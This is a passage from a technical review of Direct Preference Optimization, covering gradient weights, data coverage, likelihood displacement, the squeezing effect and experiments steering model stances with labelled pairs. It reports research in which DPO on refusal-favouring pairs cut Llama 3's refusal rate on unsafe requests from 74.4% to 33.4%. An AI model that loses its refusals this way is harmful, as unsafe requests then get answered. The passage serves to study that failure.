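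Even if the optimum allows reversals, training might in principle work mainly on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model, shows whether it does. For one pair, let m be the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the change in m. The gradient for the pair is therefore

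−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the σ term weights the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight can make the model degenerate.

Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the weight is σ(0), or one half, for every pair, even if the reference model favours the chosen or the rejected answer by a million to one. The weight then falls as training shifts the lean towards the chosen answer. With beta at 0.1, it is 0.38 after a shift of 5 and 0.1 after a shift of 22. If training on other pairs shifts the lean towards the rejected answer instead, the weight rises above one half.

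Without the reference model, the loss would push hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong, whereas DPO initially pushes equally on all pairs. The first weight would be σ(0.92), or 0.72, for a starting lean of −9.2, and 0.28 for a lean of +9.2.

Cho argues in *Continued musing on DPO* that DPO learns largely from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, but he derives this after replacing DPO's logarithmic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair meets its target. He also gives the reference term its own multiplier, gamma. When gamma is much larger than beta, pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly meet their target from the start, so the model learns nothing from them. Standard DPO sets gamma equal to beta, which makes Cho's hinge loss start at zero for every pair. He suggests that the original DPO loss would also be close to zero, but it starts at 0.693, with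 a gradient weight of one half.

He is right that fitting the labels requires a shift of a certain size, which may not be enough to put the answers in the correct order. If the reference model's lean is −20 and the required shift is 13.9, the model still favours the rejected answer at the optimum.

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows the same symmetry. If answers don't influence one another, a training step raises an answer when it wins more of its comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict. At the start, those rewards predict that every answer will win half its comparisons, so the first step raises any answer that wins more than half, however rare it was. In a real network, answers do influence one another through shared parameters, so equal weights don't guarantee that training will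 reverse rankings as readily as it reinforces them.

### Labels that always agree

The worked figures assume that many raters judge each pair and that some disagree. If everyone prefers one answer, p equals 1 and the reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability at any value of beta, so beta has no effect even though it should hold the model near its reference.

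Small samples can make a preference look unanimous even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer an answer and three of them judge the pair, all three choose it about half the time. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, only one person judged each pair, so every pair looks unanimous. A model can recover a majority of roughly 80% only by pooling labels across similar prompts and answers. Where it can memorise a pair instead, widening the gap between the two answers keeps lowering the loss, so the size of the final shift depends on when training stops. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF partly avoids this because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite.

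"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes another loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself where DPO uses its log-odds. At the IPO optimum, the shift in the model's lean between two answers (the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities) equals the difference between their average win rates, divided by beta. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at a beta of 0.1 the shift can't exceed 10. An answer that starts out a million times less likely than the other would need a shift of 13.8 to become equally likely, so IPO couldn't reverse that preference. DPO can produce such large reversals because it uses log-odds, and other ways of training on the same pairs may not be able to.

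### Answers outside the pairs

The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside the preference pairs. In 2024, two groups used this fact to show that DPO isn't equivalent to RLHF, although its derivation had suggested that it was.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every solution reachable by PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every solution that does. Its counterexample has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Any model that never produces the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO can't reach this model because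 its penalty applies to the model's own samples and rules out any answer the reference model never produces.

Here DPO would create a behaviour in the strictest sense, since the reference probability was exactly zero. But the example shows only that the loss permits this model, and a real language model never assigns an exact zero. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. In one case, the preference data didn't cover an answer, and DPO still raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23, a much milder effect.

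Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned the problem into a condition on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers that a trained model might give. In their analysis, the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant C such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every model π and every answer. They proved that DPO needs this condition for any guarantee of approaching the optimum, and that it is also sufficient if the implicit rewards are accurate on average over the reference model's answers. RLHF needs the bound only for models near the reference, because it measures the distance on fresh samples and can penalise drift as it happens.

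Their proof also uses three answers, of which the reference model covers two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for both covered answers that are slightly too low. Each covered answer then gets a little less probability than it should, and the remainder goes to the third. A small beta magnifies these errors, as it does small majorities. With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each reward leaves 9.5% of the probability for an answer that nobody judged.

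Song and colleagues also tested whether DPO drifts from the reference model in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise forum posts, once with DPO and once with a hybrid that adds a KL penalty on the model's own samples. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49, while the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50.5%. So at least some of DPO's drift was unnecessary for better summaries.

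Later work has qualified these results. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could arrive at the model in Song and colleagues' counterexample. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, showed that much of the weakness comes from the KL penalty. They replace log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. This version needs the data to cover only the good model that it is meant to match, not every possible model. It also requires a much larger reward gap for extreme reversals. At a beta of 0.1, moving an answer from one in a million to an even chance against a single rival would take a gap of about 50,000, compared with 1.4 for DPO.

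Coverage also limits what DPO can do with a model's own samples. By the log-odds rule, a 72% majority can make a one-in-10,000 answer as likely as its rival. But if developers draw both answers in every pair from the reference model, only about two pairs in 10,000 will contain that answer, and DPO can't learn that raters like an answer they never see. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that poor coverage slows any method that learns only from the starting model's samples. Drawing fresh pairs from the updated model after each round is much faster in their analysis, because each round makes good answers more common in the next round's data. Developers can also avoid the problem by taking chosen answers from another model, as the Olmo 3 team did.

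Repeated rounds carry a risk if developers also replace the reference model each time, because the log-odds rule then applies afresh in every round. At a beta of 0.1, a 55% majority shifts the log-odds by only 2 per round, but seven such rounds would overturn odds of a million to one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed such loops mainly for IPO and found similar behaviour for DPO. When raters order the answers consistently, aggressive updates on the model's own samples can concentrate almost all the probability on a few answers. When preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the model can oscillate indefinitely. Chen and colleagues also note that, without restrictive assumptions such as Bradley-Terry, the optimum can depend on which answers developers sample. The choice of pairs can then change which answer ranks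 highest, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### Shared parameters

The closed-form optimum assumes that the probability of every answer to every prompt can be adjusted separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others too. Gopalan and colleagues showed that this alone can make DPO go wrong, even with unlimited clean data and a reference model that covers all possible answers evenly.

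The example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable, so no setting can raise both. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, which raters usually reject, DPO raises θ. The model ends up more likely to give the first answer than the second, although 73% of raters would choose the second over the first.

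The model had no preference between those two answers beforehand, so DPO created one, and it is the opposite of the raters' preference. This happens because of the mix of comparisons in the data and the way the model links the probabilities of different answers. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large values of beta, where the model stays close to its reference. A real model has billions of parameters and would rarely be this constrained, but the example shows that accurate labels are not enough to prevent unintended preferences.

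Shared parameters can also help DPO favor a good answer that is missing from its training data. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues trained DPO on pairs drawn from only 50 of the answers, excluding the best one. DPO still made the best answer more probable, because it had features that raters liked in the other answers. The preferred answers in the data became less probable on average, which is called likelihood displacement. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen answers, but the data no longer contained any information about which of them were good.

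Language models show the same kind of spillover. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more probable. An answer with a similar meaning also became noticeably more probable, although it wasn't in the data, while unrelated answers barely changed. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, such changes can also affect its answers to questions that aren't in the preference data. This is one way Olmo 3 could have become more sycophantic during DPO, even though almost none of its preference pairs showed a user objecting to a correct answer.

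## What happens to answer probabilities during training

On most training pairs, DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, as its mathematics predicts, but usually not enough to change which of the two is more probable. Researchers found this by recording log-probabilities during training. They also found that both answers in a pair can lose probability while the model's most probable answer gains it, an outcome the preference labels don't specify.

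### Rankings before and after DPO

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Unlike the implicit reward, ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the reference model. If training moves the chosen answer's log-probability from 5 below the rejected answer's to 1 below, the implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer, but the ranking is still wrong because the rejected answer remains more likely.

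They tested openly available models on samples from six preference datasets, and most of the models had an accuracy below 60%. Two of the models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, had versions from before and after DPO. The table shows their accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF (the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used) and on AlpacaFarm, a set of pairs that several people had judged. The per-token columns use the average log-probability per token, which removes the advantage of short answers.

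| Model | HH-RLHF, whole answer | HH-RLHF, per token | AlpacaFarm, whole answer | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

DPO hardly changed any of these figures. Chen and colleagues also put the raters' votes into the log-odds rule to calculate how well the models would rank the AlpacaFarm pairs at the optimum. Across betas from 0.01 to 10, the median for Zephyr was 99%, but they measured 42%. This comparison is harsh on Zephyr because its developers hadn't trained it on those votes.

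To follow rankings during training, Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They trained Llama 2 for one pass through the data and the other two models for five. They then sorted 1,000 random training pairs into four groups: those in the right order before and after training, those in the wrong order both times, those DPO corrected, and those it changed from right to wrong.

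The loss fell and the margin between the answers' implicit rewards grew in every group except the last. Yet at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached this checkpoint at the end of the first pass. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting (fitting its training pairs better while doing worse on new ones). Most of the pairs ranked correctly at the lowest-loss checkpoint had been ranked correctly before training. So DPO amplified the model's existing leanings where they agreed with the labels, and weakened most of the others without reversing them.

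### How far the loss has to fall

A theorem in the same paper explains why flips are rare. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the chosen one by c. The pair's DPO loss is then −log σ(β · (lean + c)). The ranking is right when the lean is zero or more, which happens exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

The table gives this threshold for a beta of 0.1. Its last column gives the pair's weight in the gradient when the two answers become equally probable. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

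| Reference model's gap c in favour of the rejected answer | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

For a gap of 20, the push has lost about three quarters of its initial strength by the time the model gives both answers equal probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this premature satisfaction and proposes changing the loss for pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

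Some gaps in real data are far larger than any in the table. In the hardest pair that Chen and colleagues print, a user has been asking about VPN services and says they will check a review site. The rejected answer is "You're welcome." and the chosen one is a long paragraph on how to compare services. Pythia 2.8B's gap was 457.6, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to rank the chosen answer higher. At the best checkpoint the loss was 3.05, which is above its starting value, so training had widened the gap.

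### What the missing flips show

The VPN pair shows that a wrong ranking can have little to do with a preference. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a 100-token answer has a log-probability about 29 lower than a 20-token answer, regardless of content. A model could write long answers 99% of the time and still give any particular long answer a lower probability than "You're welcome." Chen and colleagues note that chosen answers tend to be longer, which helps explain accuracies below 50%. They also note that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the per-token accuracies are also close to chance. But the four-way split used the probabilities of whole answers, so many of the rankings that DPO failed to reverse probably favoured the shorter answer because of its length.

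Differences in length between two answers affect the reference model's preference and the trained model's preference about equally, so they largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This change in preference is therefore a better measure of what DPO did than the trained model's final ranking of the answers.

Developers also keep the shifts small by stopping training when the model starts to do worse on new pairs. At a beta of 0.1, when a pair's loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.5, the gap between the log-probabilities of its two answers has changed by only 4.3. The result therefore applies to ordinary training runs and isn't a limit on what DPO can do.

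A shift of that size might be enough to reverse an opinion. A model that supports a policy in 90% of its answers and opposes it in 10% has a lean of −2.2 towards opposition, which is far smaller than the gaps that length creates. If DPO moved all opposed answers relative to supportive ones by 4.3, most of the model's answers would oppose the policy, though it might still rank many individual pairs wrongly. Experiments that control the opinions in the data are needed to test whether training on pairs generalises in this way.

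Ranking answers correctly also does not guarantee better writing. At several points in training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B with the reference model's. Pythia's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early on. Later, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still falling.

The four-way split is therefore direct evidence that DPO mostly amplified leanings the model already had on the HH-RLHF pairs, but it is weaker evidence about the preferences that show up in what a model writes. The split also comes from a single dataset, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

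Follow-up work has built on the finding more than it has replicated it. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the DPO loss to put less weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, this gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled win rate of 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for ordinary DPO, and Mistral 7B 22.5%, compared with 20.6%. Putting more weight on the wrongly ranked pairs gave worse results than DPO. This fits the idea that the model benefits most from training on pairs it can already rank correctly. However, *FocalPO* defines "wrongly ranked" by the implicit reward, so these are pairs where the model has shifted toward the rejected answer, relative to the preferred one, since training began. Some of them may simply be mislabeled.

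### When the chosen answer loses probability

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained for "Yes" over "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself, such as a lower-case "yes".

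The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, h, and each token z has a vector of its own, W_z. The token's score is the product h · W_z. For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, so each token's score changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected).

Suppose the vectors have two components, one for denial and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). The update follows the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (0, −1) because their denial components cancel out. It adds 0 to the score of "No", −1 to "Never" and +0.5 to "Yes", so "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No", even though "No" is the preferred answer. Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", but this effect can be smaller.

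For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer (S_w) and over the rejected answer (S_l) and compares them:

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. Whether DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers therefore depends on the data.

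DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often, even when the training pairs favor refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals ranked above compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

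Llama 3's lean towards refusing, measured in log-odds, fell from +1.1 to −0.7. The model ended up leaning away from refusal even though none of the labels favoured compliance over refusal. The loss fell during training, so a developer who saw only the loss would have concluded that the model was learning to refuse.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a complementary account of where the probability goes, tracing it to the softmax function and the half of the DPO update that lowers the rejected answer's probability.

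In this example, a model chooses among four outputs. In the simplest case, with a step size of 1, a training step that pushes one output down subtracts 1 from that output's score, then adds to every output's score that output's own probability. The most probable output therefore gets the largest addition. The table compares one such step on an improbable output, D, with the same step on the most probable output, A.

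| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, yet A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in this simple kind of model, the output being pushed down always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the output being pushed down is already improbable. Pushing down A, by contrast, spreads probability among the alternatives.

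DPO also pushes up the chosen answer's probability, which could in principle offset this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that it often doesn't because the loss can keep falling without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured how much each half of the DPO update contributed to the answers that the finished Pythia 2.8B model would write. Raising the chosen answers' probability mattered more at first, but lowering the rejected answers' probability gradually became more important.

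Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen models with 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During DPO, the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all lost probability. They also measured the probability of the model's top choice for each next token, given the chosen answer up to that point. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers themselves (−130 to −90). They point out that the top choices needn't form a good answer, so DPO can reinforce a bias the model already had. This rise may also explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

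The most detailed recent figures come from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs and recorded the average change in log-probability from the SFT model:

- The chosen answers fell by 11.90, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less probable.
- The rejected answers fell by 26.35.
- The model's most probable output rose by 5.85, or a factor of about 350.
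- Other answers fell by 24.76.

The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45, which looks like successful training even though the chosen answers became less probable. When Mouiche and Bahi reduced the pressure on rejected answers that had already become improbable, the margin still grew by 8.5 to 8.9, and the chosen answers gained a little over 1. This supports the view that excessive pressure on rejected answers had caused the chosen answers' fall.

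The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, ordinary DPO with the same model, data and number of passes lowered the chosen answers by only 4.84. The effect also varies between models and datasets. The chosen answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5 7B but by just 0.06 in LLaMA 7B, and they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA 7B with a different dataset, UltraFeedback. Most of these runs made five or more passes through the data, whereas developers often make one, so squeezing is probably milder in normal use.

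Researchers also disagree about remedies. Ren and Sutherland proposed running SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers first, so that the rejected ones are less improbable when DPO begins. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy on Pythia-410M, and the chosen answers fell by 12.20, slightly more than without it. Training on a model's own samples should also help, since they are rarely improbable, but the pairs that made Llama 3 refuse less often were its own samples, and they caused this because the chosen and rejected answers were too similar. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as one phenomenon and attributes it to downward pushes that grow fastest in the directions where the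 loss curves most sharply.

### Strengthening an answer that no label mentions

When trainers say that DPO created or amplified a preference, they normally mean the preference in the labels. Squeezing fits neither description. In the Pythia-410M run, the model's lean towards the chosen answers over the rejected ones grew by 14.45, but its lean towards its own most probable output over the chosen answers grew by 17.75. In that second comparison, DPO amplified the model's existing lean towards its default output, which the labels did not mark as preferred.

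The non-committal models in the street-closure example show how this could mislead someone studying opinions. Those models took no side in more than 99.9% of their answers. Suppose a developer trains one of them on pairs of answers written by another model, where the chosen answer opposes the closure and the rejected one supports it. Both answers are improbable, so squeezing could make each of them rarer and the non-committal answer even more common. The lean towards opposition would rise, and by that measure DPO would have created or amplified a preference, yet the model would take sides less often than before. If the default answer already opposed the closure, the same mechanism would instead make the model more opposed, and the researcher would attribute to the labels an effect that came largely from the reference model.

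Researchers could detect this by reporting the log-probability of the model's default answer before and after training, alongside the lean and the answer frequencies. Some new methods now target that default directly. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) generates the reference model's most probable answer to each prompt, one token at a time, and penalizes it. The penalty applies only while the model being trained still makes the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one.

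## Experiments that control which opinions are trained

To test whether DPO changes the opinions a model expresses, researchers can choose the opinions in the training data, run DPO, and see which side the model then takes. This is more direct than measuring the log-probabilities of individual pairs, which depend too much on length and phrasing to settle the question. Two groups have run this test with several models and many topics. Their results suggest that DPO can reverse a model's position when the two responses in each pair clearly take opposite sides, but that a model with a strong lean changes sides only if a large enough majority of the labels favor the other side.

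### Measuring a stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracks the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through SFT and then preference training. The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

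They recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each of the three labels, not just its top choice. A model's value on a topic T is the average of these probabilities over the questions x on that topic and the sampled answers y:

v(T) = E[ ( p(support | x, y), p(neutral | x, y), p(oppose | x, y) ) ].

A value of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) means that roughly 30% of the answers support the topic, 60% are neutral and 10% oppose it. The drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers between two checkpoints. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 answers and gave the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

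This measure avoids the length problem because it depends on what the model writes, not on the probability of any particular answer. It doesn't directly measure the lean between support and opposition, but the lean can be estimated from the three shares.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on one of two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and 72% of the conversations they sampled on these topics were neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had refused to answer. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its sampled examples were supportive. SFT moved the models' mix of stances towards that of the dataset used. After SFT on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration was 0.38 higher than the base model's, and most of that change came in the first tenth of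 training. After SFT on Alpaca, its neutral share had barely changed and its supportive share was 0.15 higher.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a fixed target margin between the two answers. Stances stayed close to where SFT had left them. The paper describes the drift as minimal to none, which is slightly too strong, because its figures for three of the topics include a shift of 0.20 under PPO and one of 0.27 under SimPO. It later reports a smaller SimPO shift, 0.15 on immigration, as a modest effect of data designed to change opinions.

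They explain the stability by what they call a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair express nearly the same stance. To measure the gap, they had a model estimate the three stance probabilities for each answer and took the Euclidean distance between the two sets:

gap = √[ Σₛ ( pₛ(chosen) − pₛ(rejected) )² ].

Two neutral answers have a gap near 0, and two answers that flatly contradict each other have a gap of about 1.4. In both datasets, most gaps were very small. The answers in a pair differed mainly in length, tone or style.

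The explanation is consistent with the log-odds rule, under which training doesn't change the model's lean if supportive and opposed answers win about equally often. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value gap. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF each supplied about 61,000 pairs on many subjects, whereas every pair in the opinionated dataset that Bhatia and colleagues built afterwards concerned one of the 11 topics. That dataset therefore had both more contrast within pairs and more relevant prompts. Training on the same prompts, but with both answers in each pair taking the same stance, would have separated these two effects.

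Some standard preference data change a model's values. *Where do LLM values come from* tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with 43,960 queries after each training stage and found the largest changes in values during SFT and DPO. The two SFT stages made the model safer, and DPO made it less safe. Olmo 3's preference pairs come from a strong and a weak model, so they may contain unintended differences in values.

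### Pairs that take opposite sides

For the controlled experiment, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts related to their topics from the two preference datasets. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered each prompt twice, once instructed to support a given value and once instructed to oppose it. The researchers marked the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as chosen in the other. Both versions contained the same prompts and answers, so any difference between the two trained models comes from the labels.

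On immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's supportive share by 0.53 when the labels favoured support, and its opposed share by 0.46 when they favoured opposition. (The full results in *Value Drifts* show that the 0.46 is a rise in opposition, although the paper's text gives it as a change in support.) The table gives the changes for some of the topics, and its last row averages all 11. All the figures are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

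| Topic | Labels favour opposition: supportive | neutral | opposed | Labels favour support: supportive | neutral | opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.85 | +0.90 | +0.84 | −0.86 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | −0.40 | −0.17 | +0.57 | +0.44 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.01 | −0.79 | +0.81 | +0.30 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Immigration | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
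| Racism | +0.18 | −0.33 | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| All 11 topics | −0.06 | −0.43 | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

The abortion results are the closest real case to the non-committal models in the street-closure example. In one condition, DPO lowered the share of neutral answers by 86 percentage points, so the SFT model must have been neutral in at least 86% of its answers. After DPO, about nine answers in ten took whichever side the labels favoured. The SFT model had so rarely taken a side that DPO could train it towards either one.

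In the squeezing effect, DPO makes a model's default answer more probable at the expense of both answers in the pair. That could have made the Llama model even more neutral here, because its default was to stay neutral and another model wrote the pairs. Instead, its share of neutral answers fell on every topic when the labels favoured opposition, and on all but one when they favoured support. Squeezing may still have affected the wording of the answers, but it didn't stop the model from taking sides.

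The racism row shows that the measure has limits. Labels in favour of racism slightly lowered the supportive share, while labels against it raised both the supportive and the opposed share. Either the pairs on this topic didn't express what the instructions asked for, or GPT-4o had trouble determining what counts as supporting racism as a topic.

### Did the starting lean hold DPO back?

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly reinforces stances that SFT has already favoured and moves the model only partway towards the others. The averages give this mixed support. For the Llama model, labels favouring opposition moved the opposed share by 0.49, and labels favouring support moved the supportive share by 0.42, although their account predicts a smaller shift towards opposition. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits their account better, with average shifts of 0.23 towards opposition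 and 0.44 towards support. On climate action, labels favouring opposition lowered Qwen's supportive share by 0.37 but raised its opposed share by only 0.08, so most of the lost support became neutrality.

DPO clearly reversed the Llama model's stance on climate action. The changes in the table imply that at least 40% of its answers were supportive and at least 41% were neutral before DPO, so at most 19% were opposed. After DPO with labels favouring opposition, at least 59% were opposed and at most 17% were supportive. On immigration, the same arithmetic gives at least 48% opposed answers after training and at most 41% supportive ones, although Bhatia and colleagues cite this topic as an example of DPO failing to overturn the SFT model's stance. Changes in share are also a poor way to compare the two directions, because a smaller rise from a very low starting share can be the larger shift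 in log-odds.

The paper attributes the partial shifts to the DPO gradient being strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. This is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss, in which every pair starts with a weight of one half, whichever answer the reference model favours. If the Qwen model did resist training, it was more likely because its initial preference was larger than the shift training produced, or because its answers share parameters, which made some shifts harder than others.

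*Value Drifts* also describes the effect of beta in DPO backwards. It states that smaller values keep the model closer to its reference and larger values allow more drift, and reports that an experiment with several values of beta confirmed this. The standard derivation gives the opposite relation, as does the paper's own discussion of PPO. A larger beta could speed up early training because the gradient is proportional to beta, but common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in the gradient's overall size. The statement may just be a slip, and it isn't a reliable basis for choosing beta.

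The comparison between algorithms is weaker still. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO preserved the SFT model's stances on the opinionated data and that SimPO shifted them modestly, which they attribute to PPO's KL penalty and SimPO's fixed margin. But they trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for the other two, and that alone could account for much of the difference. Also, for models that had SFT on Alpaca, the tables for Llama and Qwen list the same drift magnitudes for every topic and method, which must be a copying error in at least one of them. If the figures are right for either model, PPO raised that model's opposed share by an average of 0.36 when the labels favoured opposition, more than DPO's 0.27.

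DPO training was also heavier here than in many pipelines, and much heavier than in the Olmo 3 retraining in *WildTrace*. It used half the learning rate of SFT and made three passes through the data. The experiment therefore shows what DPO can do with opinionated pairs, but it is weaker evidence of how far a light DPO stage would move the same model. The comparison with the standard datasets is still informative because Bhatia and colleagues used the same settings for both.

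### Eleven mixtures of opinion

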